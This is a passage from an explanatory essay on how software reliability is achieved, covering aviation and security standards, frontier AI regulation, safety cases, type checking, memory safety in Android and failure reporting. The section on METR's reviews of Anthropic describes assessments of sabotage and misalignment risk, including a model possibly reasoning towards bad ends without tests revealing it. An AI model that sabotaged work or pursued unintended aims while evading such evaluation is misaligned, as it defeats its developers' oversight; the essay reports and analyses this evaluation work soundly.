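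The little direct evidence is not encouraging. Daniels cites an analysis of software for a military transport aircraft that found no significant difference between Levels A and B in the rate of anomalies, or suspicious patterns in the code. But the two levels differ by only one objective and some independent checks, and an anomaly may never cause a failure. Daniels proposed a better test, in which two teams would verify the same open-source program to different levels and count the defects each found.

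Some indirect evidence favours DO-178. Its objectives mostly aim to make code match requirements, and Rushby finds that essentially all failures of flight software come from bad requirements and none from programming errors, as we would expect if the objectives worked. But the National Research Council committee thought requirements were the largest source of trouble in software generally, so aviation software may differ less from other software than Rushby's finding suggests.

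A standard could also improve reliability without being especially good. Graydon and Holloway suggest it may keep incompetent firms out of the market, or give certifiers grounds to insist on a safer design. Either effect requires a certifier with time and expertise as well as legal authority. In medical devices, where software showed no visible gain in reliability, Anderson reports that the US regulator's engineers have about half a day per device and see only paperwork.

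### Certificates for secure products

The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smartcards and firewalls, had official backing but few of aviation's advantages. Its rules date from the mid-1990s. For each class of product, a document called a protection profile lists the threats and what a product must do about them. A licensed laboratory then evaluates the product at one of seven levels of rigour. Graydon and Holloway report criticism that the scheme had little visible effect on measures such as the number of known vulnerabilities.

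Anderson blames incentives. The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, so vendors shop around for the one that will ask the fewest questions. Under the European scheme on which the Common Criteria drew, a laboratory could in theory lose its licence for lax work, but none ever did. An evaluation in Germany is very hard to pass and may cost three times as much as one in Hungary, where laboratories are lenient. Vendors may also write the profile themselves, and some have had the start-up code evaluated but left out most of the operating system.

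The scheme also suits products that don't change, because it doesn't cover re-evaluation after a change. Commercial software gets security patches every month, so the certified version is soon out of date. The Common Criteria have done better in specialised markets such as smartcards, where for a time a committee of European intelligence agencies kept evaluations honest. Britain withdrew from the scheme in 2019.

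DO-178, the standard for aviation software, and the Common Criteria, the standard for security products, are both long, detailed and expensive to follow. Aviation regulators investigate failures and can ground the fleet, and a crash can cost the manufacturer billions. But a security vendor can often sell a certified product that turns out to be weak and leave its customers to bear the loss. This comparison suggests that enforcement and who bears the losses matter at least as much as the text of the standard.

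### What binds frontier developers

No authority certifies frontier models as the FAA certifies aircraft. The closest equivalent is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, in its rules for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and medical devices. Regulators will presume that a maker complies with the Act if it follows approved technical standards. The European Commission asked the standards bodies to deliver these by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products that already have safety rules. These standards cover particular uses of AI, and the most capable general-purpose models are subject to separate requirements.

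A code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers one way to meet those duties, though, like DO-178, it is not the only accepted way. Developers who sign must write a safety framework, assess the most serious risks before releasing a model and report the results to the Commission. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. Most leading Western developers signed the code, but Meta refused.

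American states rely more on disclosure. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), in the trade publication The Paypers, reports that California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026 and that New York will do so from January 2027. Both states also require incident reports. Illinois goes further with a law, signed in July 2026, that will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. This is the first such state requirement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

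Under these rules, an AI developer decides how much risk is acceptable, because it writes its own framework and can rewrite it. In aviation, regulators set the one-in-a-billion target, and Boeing cannot change it. In Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin objects that when Anthropic revised its safety policy, it dropped unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. He adds that Anthropic's separate "frontier compliance framework" has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends both changes as necessary for flexibility.

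Amodei has a point, since nobody yet knows which rules would make a frontier model safe, and a premature standard could lock in the wrong practices. But if an auditor can only check whether a developer keeps its own promises, a developer that promises less will pass more easily.

### Safety cases

Without an established standard, a developer can write a safety case, a step-by-step argument that the risk of using its system for a particular purpose in a particular setting is acceptable. The argument starts with a claim, such as that a reactor will shut down when it should, and divides that claim into smaller ones until each is supported by tests, analysis or experience. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries followed.

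Rushby sees the same structure implicit in a standard. The committee that wrote DO-178B must have had reasons to think its 66 objectives would make software safe, but it did not write most of them down, so it is hard to tell whether a new method would work as well or whether an objective suits an unusual system. A safety case states the reasons, so it can fit a new technology better. But a single company's safety case lacks the collective experience behind a standard, and the people who write it want it to succeed. After a Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found that its safety case had been worthless.

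Researchers began adapting safety cases to frontier AI in 2024. The UK AI Security Institute made this a research programme, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their frameworks. A typical argument was that a model could not help with a serious cyberattack because it had failed a range of relevant tests.

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at York, object that such arguments start too late. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds into it are only one part of the evidence. AI safety cases have mostly covered the decision to release a finished model. They seldom address whether the developer should have left dangerous material out of the training data, or avoided a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read. Feakins and colleagues also found a published example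 that cited test results for a claim without explaining why the results supported it.

The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes a more basic objection. Greenblatt argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence, and that writing a case for safety harms people's reasoning. A team that has to show its model is safe may stop looking once it has a presentable argument. Safety engineers call this problem "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues reply that this criticism applies only to a poor version of the method, because developers making a proper safety case gather evidence about risk from the start of development.

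The reply is reasonable, but it depends on developers knowing which early decisions make a system safer. Engineers can usually explain why a stronger fan blade survives a bird strike. AI developers know much less about how a change in training will alter a model's behaviour, so records of careful decisions are weaker evidence that the model is safe. A safety case could still be useful if developers had to state what they did not know and a critic had the access and power to challenge them.

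### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has published some of the fullest arguments of this kind. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its section on misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend, on eight main claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an examination of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models. Including training in the evidence partly answers the objection from York.

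METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, acted as an outside critic in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic supplied an unredacted draft, written answers and interviews with staff. METR agreed that two Claude models posed little risk of catastrophic sabotage, but thought one of them could be reasoning towards bad ends without Anthropic's tests making this obvious. An early draft of the review listed six significant problems. The final version listed three, partly because Anthropic had improved its argument in response, as programmers correct code after an inspection.

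Part of the case for very low risk in 2025 was that the models were too unreliable to do much damage. Anthropic reported that one model often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers a later model, METR again agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. Airlines gain confidence in new aircraft in a similar way, but over years and with a small fleet at first, whereas a frontier developer can give a new model to millions of people in a day.

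The review of the August 2026 report was less favourable. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and only secondarily on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. An argument based on limited abilities weakens as models become more capable, so Anthropic will need much better evidence about its safeguards to reach the same conclusion in future.

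METR wrote that review from Anthropic's internal report alone, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) later announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

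Under the new arrangement, METR and Anthropic soon disagreed about whether a model had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for the risk that AI will automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could see more than before, but its readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust. Aircraft companies also keep their internal data private, but the FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft, while METR can only publish its opinion.

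Reviews at companies other than Anthropic are at an earlier stage. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the science of evaluation and the evaluators' independence.

Payment is one reason for the second doubt. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators may see or how they should report. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would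 be better.

The history of the Common Criteria supports that view, since laboratories had reason to please the vendors who paid them. But publicly funded evaluation can be slow. From 1985 to 2000, the US National Security Agency used public money to evaluate secure computers under a scheme known as the Orange Book. An evaluation could take two or three years, and according to Anderson, the products that passed were always obsolete.

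## Tools and languages that rule out errors

Inspections and audits work only while people keep doing them carefully, but some checks don't depend on that care. If a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, rejects code with a certain kind of error, nobody can ship that error, even when the project is running late. People who credit tools and languages with the largest lasting gains in reliability argue that this is why the gains last. NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory declined once managers stopped funding it, but a firm that has moved to a safer language keeps the benefit after its careful managers leave.

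Hoare made an early version of this argument, starting with structured programming. Programmers in the 1960s relied heavily on an instruction that jumped to any other point in the program, so to understand a line, people had to work out every route the program might have taken to reach it. Structured programming replaces jumps with loops and if-statements, which people can understand one at a time. Many programmers were proud of their jumps and thought the alternative unnatural. According to Hoare, a theorem settled the matter at IBM by showing that an interpreter without jumps could run any program that had them. This meant that no task needed jumps, so managers could ban them without having to show programmers how to rewrite each program.

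Hoare's other examples are data types and information hiding. A type limits the values a variable may take, and a compiler can check those limits. Information hiding conceals the inner workings of a component so that programmers working on other components cannot depend on them. Both ideas go back to research on mathematical logic, and Hoare thought that much of the best practice of 1996 rested on research completed more than twenty years earlier. He had helped to found that research, and he gives no defect counts to show what it achieved. But these ideas were in use early enough to help explain the reliability of large programs in the 1990s, unlike most of the newer tools.

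### How the checks work

Type checking compares the way a program uses each value with the kind of value it should be. Gao, Bird and Barr (2017), in *To Type or Not to Type*, give an example in JavaScript, the main language of web pages:

```
function addNumbers(x, y) { return x + y; }
addNumbers(3, "0")
```

The quotation marks make "0" text. JavaScript turns the 3 into text as well, joins the two and returns "30". In TypeScript, Microsoft's version of JavaScript with types, the programmer can declare that x and y are numbers, and the checker then rejects the second line before the program runs. If the programmer had typed a minus sign instead of a plus, the checker would not have reported an error, because subtracting two numbers also gives a number.

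Here is a different error, in the language C:

```
char buf[512];
void store(unsigned i, char c) {
    if (i <= 512) buf[i] = c;
}
```

The buffer has 512 places, numbered 0 to 511. If i is 512, the program writes one place past the end, over whatever is there. C's type checker accepts this code because i is a whole number and c is a character. A static analyser, which examines code without running it, can catch this error. It works out that i may be anything from 0 to 512 when the program writes to the buffer, compares this range with the buffer's size and gives a warning. On larger programs the analyser has to approximate, because no algorithm can answer such questions for every program. It therefore gives some false alarms and misses some real errors.

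Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzzer that chose i at random from the 4.3 billion values of a 32-bit number would be very unlikely to hit 512. Practical fuzzers improve the odds by favouring extreme values and inputs that reach new parts of the code. They also add checks that make the program crash on a stray write, because otherwise it might keep running. A crash is a real failure, but a long run without one proves nothing about the inputs that the fuzzer didn't try.

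A formal proof covers every input. An engineer writes a specification, in this case that the program never writes outside the buffer, and then constructs a proof that the code meets it, and a computer checks each step. The proof must show that any `i` that passes the test is less than 512. It fails because `<=` allows `i` to be 512, and succeeds once the programmer changes `<=` to `<`. The proved program could still be wrong, because if the customer numbers the places from 1, it will store every character one place too far along.

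### Drivers, compilers and kernels

In practice, the problem with static analysis was false alarms, because programmers soon ignore a tool that is often wrong. Microsoft's work on device drivers, the programs that let Windows control hardware such as printers, shows how long this took to overcome. A faulty driver can crash the whole computer. *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier* (2004) describes a project that Microsoft Research began in early 2000, and a tool built on it that checks a driver's source code against rules for interacting with the core of Windows. A rule might forbid a driver from releasing a lock it does not hold.

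The tool replaces the driver with a simpler model that tracks only a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the driver holds the lock. It then searches every path through the model for a broken rule. If it finds one, it checks whether the real driver could follow that path. If the driver couldn't, the tool adds another fact to the model and searches again.

A new version of the tool cut the false alarm rate from 25.7 per cent to under 4 per cent on one class of drivers, and the rate on another class was below 0.05 per cent. Microsoft could then make the check compulsory for Windows 7 drivers, about nine years after the research began. With so few false alarms, programmers could trust the warnings, but these figures don't measure how many crashes the tool prevented. The tool could also enforce only the rules that someone had written down, a little over sixty in 2006.

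Compilers allow a direct comparison between proved and unproved software. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) describes a 2011 experiment with CSmith, a tool that generated random C programs and translated each one with several compilers. If the translated programs gave different answers, at least one compiler was wrong. CSmith found hundreds of bugs in the mainstream compilers. CompCert's developers had proved its central algorithms correct, and CSmith found only a handful of bugs in it, all in the unproved parts. The testers used about six years of processor time trying to break CompCert, and nobody has yet found a bug in the proved parts.

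The experiment also shows that fuzzing can find errors that ordinary use misses, because the mainstream compilers were already among the most heavily used programs in the world. But proof took a lot of work. seL4, a small operating-system kernel released in 2009, had 10,000 lines of C and 200,000 lines of proof, and the proofs have since grown to more than a million lines. The National Academies found that successful projects mostly involved small, critical components and specialists, often with doctorates in the subject, who worked over a long period. CompCert and seL4 did not exist when Hoare wrote that proof had played only a small direct part in making software reliable, and they still account for a tiny share of the world's code.

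### Memory safety in Android

The best evidence that a language can remove a whole class of errors comes from Android, Google's operating system for phones. A program is memory safe if it can access only the memory it is allowed to use. Writing past the end of a buffer or using memory after releasing it breaks this rule. Attackers value such flaws because the right input can overwrite data that controls what the program does next, or even make it run the attacker's code. The Internet Worm of 1988 spread partly this way.

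For the next three decades, programmers tried to make C and C++ safer with coding rules, analysers, fuzzers and defences against attack. According to the National Academies, memory-safety flaws still caused more than 70 per cent of the security vulnerabilities that Google's Chromium browser team reported in 2021.

Java and many other languages were already memory safe, but programs written in them usually pause to find memory they can reuse, and the delay is sometimes too long for an operating system. Rust, which Mozilla began developing in 2009, avoids these pauses. Its compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that might use that memory after it has been released. If a running program tries to write past the end of a buffer, Rust stops the program, which is still a failure but is much less useful to an attacker than a completed write.

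Android's developers began to favour memory-safe languages for new code around 2019 and left most of the old code alone. *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (Google, 2024) reported that memory-safety flaws fell from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that the share had dropped below 20 per cent for the first time. The number of these flaws also fell, apart from a slight rise in 2023.

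Most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024, so the size of the fall needs explaining. Google's explanation is that vulnerabilities have a half-life. People keep finding and fixing them, so code that has been in use for years has fewer left per line than new code. If a vulnerability survives for 2.5 years on average, the share remaining after *t* years is e^(−*t*/2.5). After five years that is 14 per cent, so five-year-old code has 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code.

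Suppose a team has long been adding 100 memory-safety flaws a year in new C++ code. About 250 are present at any time, and people find about 100 a year. The team then writes all new code in Rust, which we assume adds none, and changes the old code only to fix the flaws people find. In the fifth year, people find only about 17 flaws, although nearly all the C++ is still there. In Google's simulation, the switch takes ten years and the amount of unsafe code keeps growing, but vulnerabilities still fall sharply.

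Research by Alexopoulos and colleagues, which Google cites, gives this some independent support. It found that most vulnerabilities in open-source programs were in new or recently changed code. The vulnerabilities in that research had longer average lifetimes, which would make the density in five-year-old code 3.4 times lower than in new code, instead of 7.4 times. However, researchers can measure how long a flaw survived only after someone has found it. Old code may contain many flaws that present methods miss, and a better search method could reveal them all at once.

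### How far to trust Google's figures

Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with about 1,000 for its C and C++ code. The Rust estimate is based on one buffer overflow in about 5 million lines, which developers found and fixed before public release. The overflow was possible because about 4 per cent of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things the compiler can't check. Android's memory allocator would also have kept attackers from exploiting it, by surrounding the buffer with guard pages that make a stray write crash the program.

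One flaw is weak evidence for a rate, but the gap would remain large even if the true rate were much higher. The usual 95 per cent interval for a single observed flaw extends to an expected number of 5.6, or 1.1 per million lines. The Rust code is also newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws. If it were one year old on average and its flaws surfaced at the rate in the example above, only a third of them would have appeared so far. Correcting for both problems raises the upper limit to about 3.4 per million lines, which is still about 300 times lower than 1,000.

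Other objections are harder to quantify. All the figures come from Google, which chose Rust and has given the Rust Foundation $1 million. Google was also making its existing C and C++ code safer over the same years, which probably explains part of the fall.

The rollback figures reflect more than security, since a rollback withdraws a change already in the product, usually because it broke something. Among medium and large changes, Android's developers rolled back Rust about a quarter as often as C++. Rust changes also needed about 20 per cent fewer revisions and spent 25 per cent less time in review. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by Google's own Android developers, many of whom write both languages, so differences in skill are unlikely to explain all of this. But the C++ changes may often have been to old, tangled components, while the Rust changes extended new ones. Comparing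 new C++ components with new Rust ones would be more convincing.

Even if Google's figures are exactly right, most of Android's remaining vulnerabilities are not memory-safety vulnerabilities. Google expected 36 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2024. If these were 24 per cent of the total, about 114 others were of different kinds, such as mistakes in deciding who may see what.

### The dispute over GitHub

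Comparisons of languages across many organisations have given much less clear results. *A Large-Scale Study of Programming Languages and Code Quality in Github* (Ray, Posnett and colleagues, 2017) examined 728 open-source projects in 17 languages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The researchers counted a change as a bug fix if its description contained a word such as "bug", "fix" or "error", and allowed for each project's age, size, number of developers and number of changes. If a project in an average language had four bug fixes, they would expect about 4.8 in an otherwise similar project in C++ and 3.1 in Haskell, which has strict types. Language accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation their model explained, and they warned that even this might reflect the kind of people who choose each language.

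In *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality*, Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2019) re-examined the data and found serious errors. With ten professional developers, they checked 400 changes and estimated that 36 per cent of the supposed bug fixes were not bug fixes. One had been counted because it mentioned "infix" operators, and "infix" contains "fix". The data also included TypeScript from 2003, years before the language existed, because some translation files had the same file extension. The 2014 version of the study had linked 11 languages to unusually high or low numbers of bugs, and only 4 of these links remained after the corrections. Under Berger and colleagues' final estimates, the four bug fixes would become about 4.7 in C++ and 3.5 in Haskell.

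Ray, Devanbu and Filkov replied in *Rebuttal to Berger et al., TOPLAS 2019* (2019) that the new analysis had largely reproduced their results, and that both sides accepted there might be no effect. Berger, Maj and colleagues maintained their criticism in *FSE/CACM Rebuttal* (2019). In *Applying Bayesian Analysis Guidelines to Empirical Software Engineering Data* (2021), Furia, Torkar and Feldt tried other statistical methods on the original data and found no simple answer to which languages are more prone to faults.

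These findings are consistent with Android's, because the GitHub study measured bugs in general and Android's figures cover security vulnerabilities. Memory errors made up only about 5 per cent of the bugs in the GitHub study, so a language that eliminated them would hardly change the total. In Android in 2019, they made up 76 per cent of the security vulnerabilities. A language can therefore greatly improve a product's security without much changing its defect density.

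Gao and colleagues took 400 bugs from public JavaScript projects, added types to the faulty code and found that a type checker would have caught 15 per cent. The true benefit may be larger, because these bugs had already reached the shared code, often after tests and reviews, and a checker would also catch many that never get that far. It may also be smaller, because the researchers knew from the eventual fix where each bug was, and so where to add types. *To Type or Not to Type?* (Bogner, 2022) compared whole projects on GitHub and found that those using TypeScript did not necessarily have fewer bugs. On average, TypeScript projects took 33.0 days to fix a bug, compared with 31.9 days for JavaScript projects.

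When there are fewer type errors, other kinds of error make up a larger share of the total. *From Logic to Toolchains* (Tang, Alimadadi and Sumner, 2026) sorted 633 bugs from 16 TypeScript projects and found that only 4 were crashes of the running program, while 172 came from build tools and configuration. Two projects supplied 72 of those 172. Without those projects, the share falls from 27 to 18 per cent but is still the largest of any category. TypeScript programmers now depend on many more tools than JavaScript programmers once did, so the share is large partly because the tools brought new bugs, and not only because there are fewer type errors.

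Checks on code can also miss faults in data. In July 2024, a flawed configuration file from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. According to Shaw's summary in *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), the company first explained that it had validated the code in February and that the July release contained only data.

### Code and proofs from AI systems

AI systems now write much ordinary software, and nobody yet has a good measure of how many defects they leave in it. The National Academies warned in 2025 that language models tended to produce code with vulnerabilities, because they learn from code that people wrote. Models have improved quickly since then. But the warning is also a reason to use safer languages, because a Rust compiler applies the same rules to code whether a person or a model wrote it.

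Fixing defects requires knowing what the program was meant to do. Shaw, a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, describes several papers from a 2026 conference in which researchers used AI to work out the design of existing programs. The AI systems mostly recovered the modules and the connections between them, but not the programmers' reasons for choosing that structure, which are often in people's heads and not in the code. Without this information, an AI system can fix one defect and introduce another by breaking an assumption that nobody wrote down. Human programmers do this too, as the FDA's figures on defects from maintenance show, but they can sometimes ask a colleague about the design.

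Early comparisons between human and AI code could also be misleading, because software contains defects that no user has run into yet. The software blog fffej compares these to accidents that have happened but haven't been reported, which insurers must allow for. If AI makes the amount of code grow faster than its use, each line is used less and its defects take longer to appear.

For example, suppose a firm produces three times as much code and its customers use the software one and a half times as much. Each line then gets half as much use as before, so a defect that used to take a year to surface on average will take two. After six months, customers will have found 22 per cent of the defects instead of 39 per cent, so AI code that is no better than the old code will seem to have little more than half as many defects per line. This is true only if only users find bugs. If AI systems also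 test the software by imitating users, as the blog suggests, the delay could shrink or disappear.

AI may make the biggest difference to proof, which was already getting faster for other reasons. In the 1990s, the tools behind SHOLIS, a British system for helicopter landings at sea, could take hours or days to check a single small part of the program. By 2011, when Britain's air traffic controllers got iFACTS, the same family of tools could prove more than 150,000 facts about its 250,000 lines of code in about three hours. In 2024 Amazon switched to a proved version of the program that decides who may use its customers' cloud resources. The program makes more than a billion decisions a second, and the new version is three times as fast as the old one. The National Academies report that Amazon's engineers wanted proof partly because it let them change the program quickly without fear of breaking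 it.

An AI system that writes proofs can lower the cost much further, and it doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the proof checker rejects any faulty proof and the system can try again. A firm could then afford to prove far more of its ordinary software correct. Someone would still have to get the specification right, which Boeing failed to do with the 737 MAX.

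## Repair in use: failure reports, updates and safety margins

Part of the case for repair in use as the main cause of reliability is that customers, who have to live with the results, can often tell when a specification is wrong, which a proof can't reveal. On this account, large programs always reached customers with thousands of defects, but suppliers removed the few that caused most of the trouble. The timing also supports this account, since IBM was already working this way in the early 1980s, before the CMM or Rust existed.

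### Defects that strike often and defects that almost never do

Programmers mostly fix bugs after they cause failures, which doesn't stop new bugs from being introduced. Even so, the failure rate drops quickly, at least at first. Hoare suggests that this is because there are two populations of bugs. Some cause failures almost immediately, so programmers and early customers soon find and remove them. Many more hardly ever cause failures, and people can live with them comfortably.

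Rare failures stay rare because customers use even the most general programs in repetitive ways that exercise only a tiny fraction of the paths through the code. When a customer receives a new version, nearly all the failures occur when they first run their existing programs with it. Reports then fall to a low, almost constant rate.

At that stage, Hoare says, a typical newly found defect might not cause another failure for 5,000 years. If customers find 100 such defects a year, and each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing a failure in any year, the program must contain about 100 × 5,000 = 500,000 of them. Even if the supplier fixed every reported defect without making a mistake, it would remove only 1,000 in ten years, and the failure rate would drop by 0.2 per cent. A drop of 20 per cent would take about a thousand years. Hoare concludes that both supplier and customer are better off leaving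 such defects alone.

Hoare gives no source for the 5,000 years, but the figure matches a 1984 study by Edward Adams of IBM. According to Derek Jones's *What do we know about software reliability?* (2020), Adams had an unusual record of how much customers had used the software, which IBM kept because it charged by machine usage. Adams assumed that each defect caused failures at random, at its own rate, and estimated how those rates varied. Most of the benefit came from removing a fairly small number of high-rate defects, most of them found early. Adams thought that once a program had accumulated some hundreds of months of use, the typical customer should usually wait for a defect to cause trouble before installing the fix.

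Later accounts of Adams's data disagree about how many of the defects rarely caused failures. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports that about a third of them each caused a failure once in 5,000 years of execution. *Dependability Assessment of Software-based Systems* (Littlewood, 2005) gives the share as more than 60 per cent and describes the 5,000 years as time across a worldwide population of users.

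Hoare's figure of half a million defects depends on the assumption that each defect strikes once in 5,000 calendar years across all customers together. If the 5,000 years are instead running time on one computer, and 1,000 computers run the program, each defect will strike somewhere about every five years. Then 100 discoveries a year imply only 500 defects, and fixing those found in the first year would remove nearly a fifth of the total. On either reading, each customer would see a failure of this kind only about once in ten years.

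Defects found in testing are a poor guide to which parts of a program will fail in use. *Software metrics* (Fenton and Neil, 1999) describes a study of two releases of a large commercial system. Almost all the defects found in testing were in modules that later had almost no failures in operation, probably because testers had worked harder on those modules, though the study had no record of their effort.

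### How fast repair can work

Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, show how much improvement repair guarantees under ideal conditions. Suppose a defect causes failures at a rate λ, and the supplier fixes it the first time it strikes. The chance that it survives for a time *t* is e^(−λ*t*), so on average it still contributes λe^(−λ*t*) to the failure rate. If λ is large, the supplier has almost certainly removed the defect by then. If λ is small, the defect hardly matters. The worst case is λ = 1/*t*, which gives a contribution of 1/(e*t*). For *N* defects, therefore,

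failure rate after time *t* ≤ *N*/(e*t*).

A program with 10,000 defects that has run for 10 million hours should fail, on average, no more than once in 2,718 hours. 100,000 computers can accumulate those 10 million hours in about four days, whereas one computer would take more than 1,100 years, which is a good reason to expect popular products to improve quickly. In practice, improvement takes longer because suppliers don't hear of every failure and customers don't install every fix. If a defect has to cause *d* failures before the supplier fixes it, the bound on the failure rate is *d* times higher.

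Each further gain in reliability also takes more running time than the last, because the remaining defects rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from tests of a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, nearly twelve times as much running time, the estimate was 1,054 units, less than four times as long.

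Littlewood reports that the average time between Windows failures rose from 300 hours with Windows 95 and 98 to about 3,000 hours, even though the system had grown. At a typical commercial rate of 30 defects per thousand lines, Windows XP would have had more than a million defects, and the average defect would cause a failure on a given computer only once in about 360,000 years of running. The tenfold gain is much better evidence of improvement than Hoare had for operating systems. But Littlewood doesn't say how it was measured, and Microsoft had also built Windows XP on a different core from Windows 95 and 98, so repair can't explain the whole gain.

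Failure rates can fall even when hardly anyone installs a repair. In *Reliability Growth in Software Products*, Jalote and Murphy (2004) followed a programming product for its first eleven months. Its maker released no new version in that time. It did offer patches, but by informal estimates fewer than 1 per cent of users downloaded them. Reported failures still fell from 0.079 to 0.013 per copy per month. Jalote and Murphy think users learned to avoid whatever caused failures, and updated other software that conflicted with the product.

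The analysis assumes that users always report the same share of failures, so some of this fall may only mean that experienced users call the support line less often. Even so, drops in failures are probably due partly to the users and not entirely to debugging.

### Safety margins

A civil engineer calculates the worst load on a beam and then makes the beam several times stronger than that load requires. Hoare thought programmers had done something similar as memory and computing power became cheap. They gave up clever tricks that saved memory, wrote simpler code, and checked for conditions that other parts of the program should already have ruled out. He thought these checks might partly explain why large systems ran less than 20 per cent of their code in normal use.

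Some systems also ran programs called software audits, which searched the main tables for implausible entries and reset them to safe values. Hoare reports that audits lengthened the average time between crashes from hours to months. That is perhaps a hundredfold gain, compared with the 0.2 per cent gained from a decade of fixing rare defects. The audits did not remove the defects that corrupted the tables, and a reset could lose data. In a telephone exchange nobody noticed the occasional loss, but Hoare would not have recommended the method for air traffic control.

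Tandem Computers, which sold systems to customers who could not tolerate outages, kept better records. Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, explains that Tandem ran important programs in pairs. Each program constantly checked its inputs and data and stopped at the first sign of an error. Its partner then took over and retried the operation. This works when a failure depends on a coincidence, such as two events arriving in an unusual order, that probably won't happen again. In the logs of several dozen systems, only one software fault in 132 recurred on the second try, according to an extract from Gray's work in *Background on “fail fast”* (2024).

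Gray guessed that Tandem's 4 million lines of code still contained several thousand bugs, but the failures reported to Tandem implied that software brought down a given system only about once every 50 years. Gray thought customers reported about half of all failures, which would make it once every 25 years. Conventional systems of the time failed every week or two, counting all causes. Gray worked for Tandem, but the gap is far too large to be explained by bias.

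### Windows Error Reporting

By the late 1990s people were running tens of millions of copies of Windows and Office, and Microsoft's programmers could no longer sort failure reports by hand. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* describes the service that Microsoft started in 1999 to sort them automatically. When a program crashes or hangs, the computer asks the user for permission to report the failure. It usually sends only a short label that identifies the program, the component and the place in the code where the failure occurred. A server counts the reports with each label. If programmers need more information, the server requests a small extract of memory from the next affected computers, and a larger extract only if that isn't enough. Programmers fix the most common failures first, and the service then directs users who hit the same failure to the fix.

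After ten years the service covered about a billion computers and could process well over 100 million reports a day. In trials of Office 2010, the 20 most common bugs accounted for 30 to 50 per cent of all reports, as we would expect from Adams's findings. Microsoft's programmers searched the Windows Vista code with static analysers, then fixed 5,000 bugs that the service found in trial versions. They were about five times as likely to fix a bug reported by the service as one reported by a person, because the service records what was happening inside the program.

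The service could also reveal causes that no single report would show. Many computers were crashing in a part of Windows that records events, and 96 per cent of them had the same driver from another company. Far fewer Windows computers overall had that driver, so Microsoft contacted the company, which found a bug that was corrupting memory. Another driver maker used the service to fix its 20 most common problems in 30 days. Within five months, its share of all crashes in the core of Windows fell from 7.6 to 3.8 per cent.

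These are Microsoft's own examples, and it may have picked the best ones. The company also had trouble grouping reports of the same bug. In the Office 2010 trials, it may have misfiled as many as 37 per cent of reports, mostly by splitting one bug among several labels. The broader evidence is a comparison of driver crashes from 2004 to 2006. Crashes fell every year for all kinds of driver except storage and anti-virus drivers, but the comparison assumes that hardware failures stayed constant, which Microsoft could not prove.

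### Updates, staged release and bad fixes

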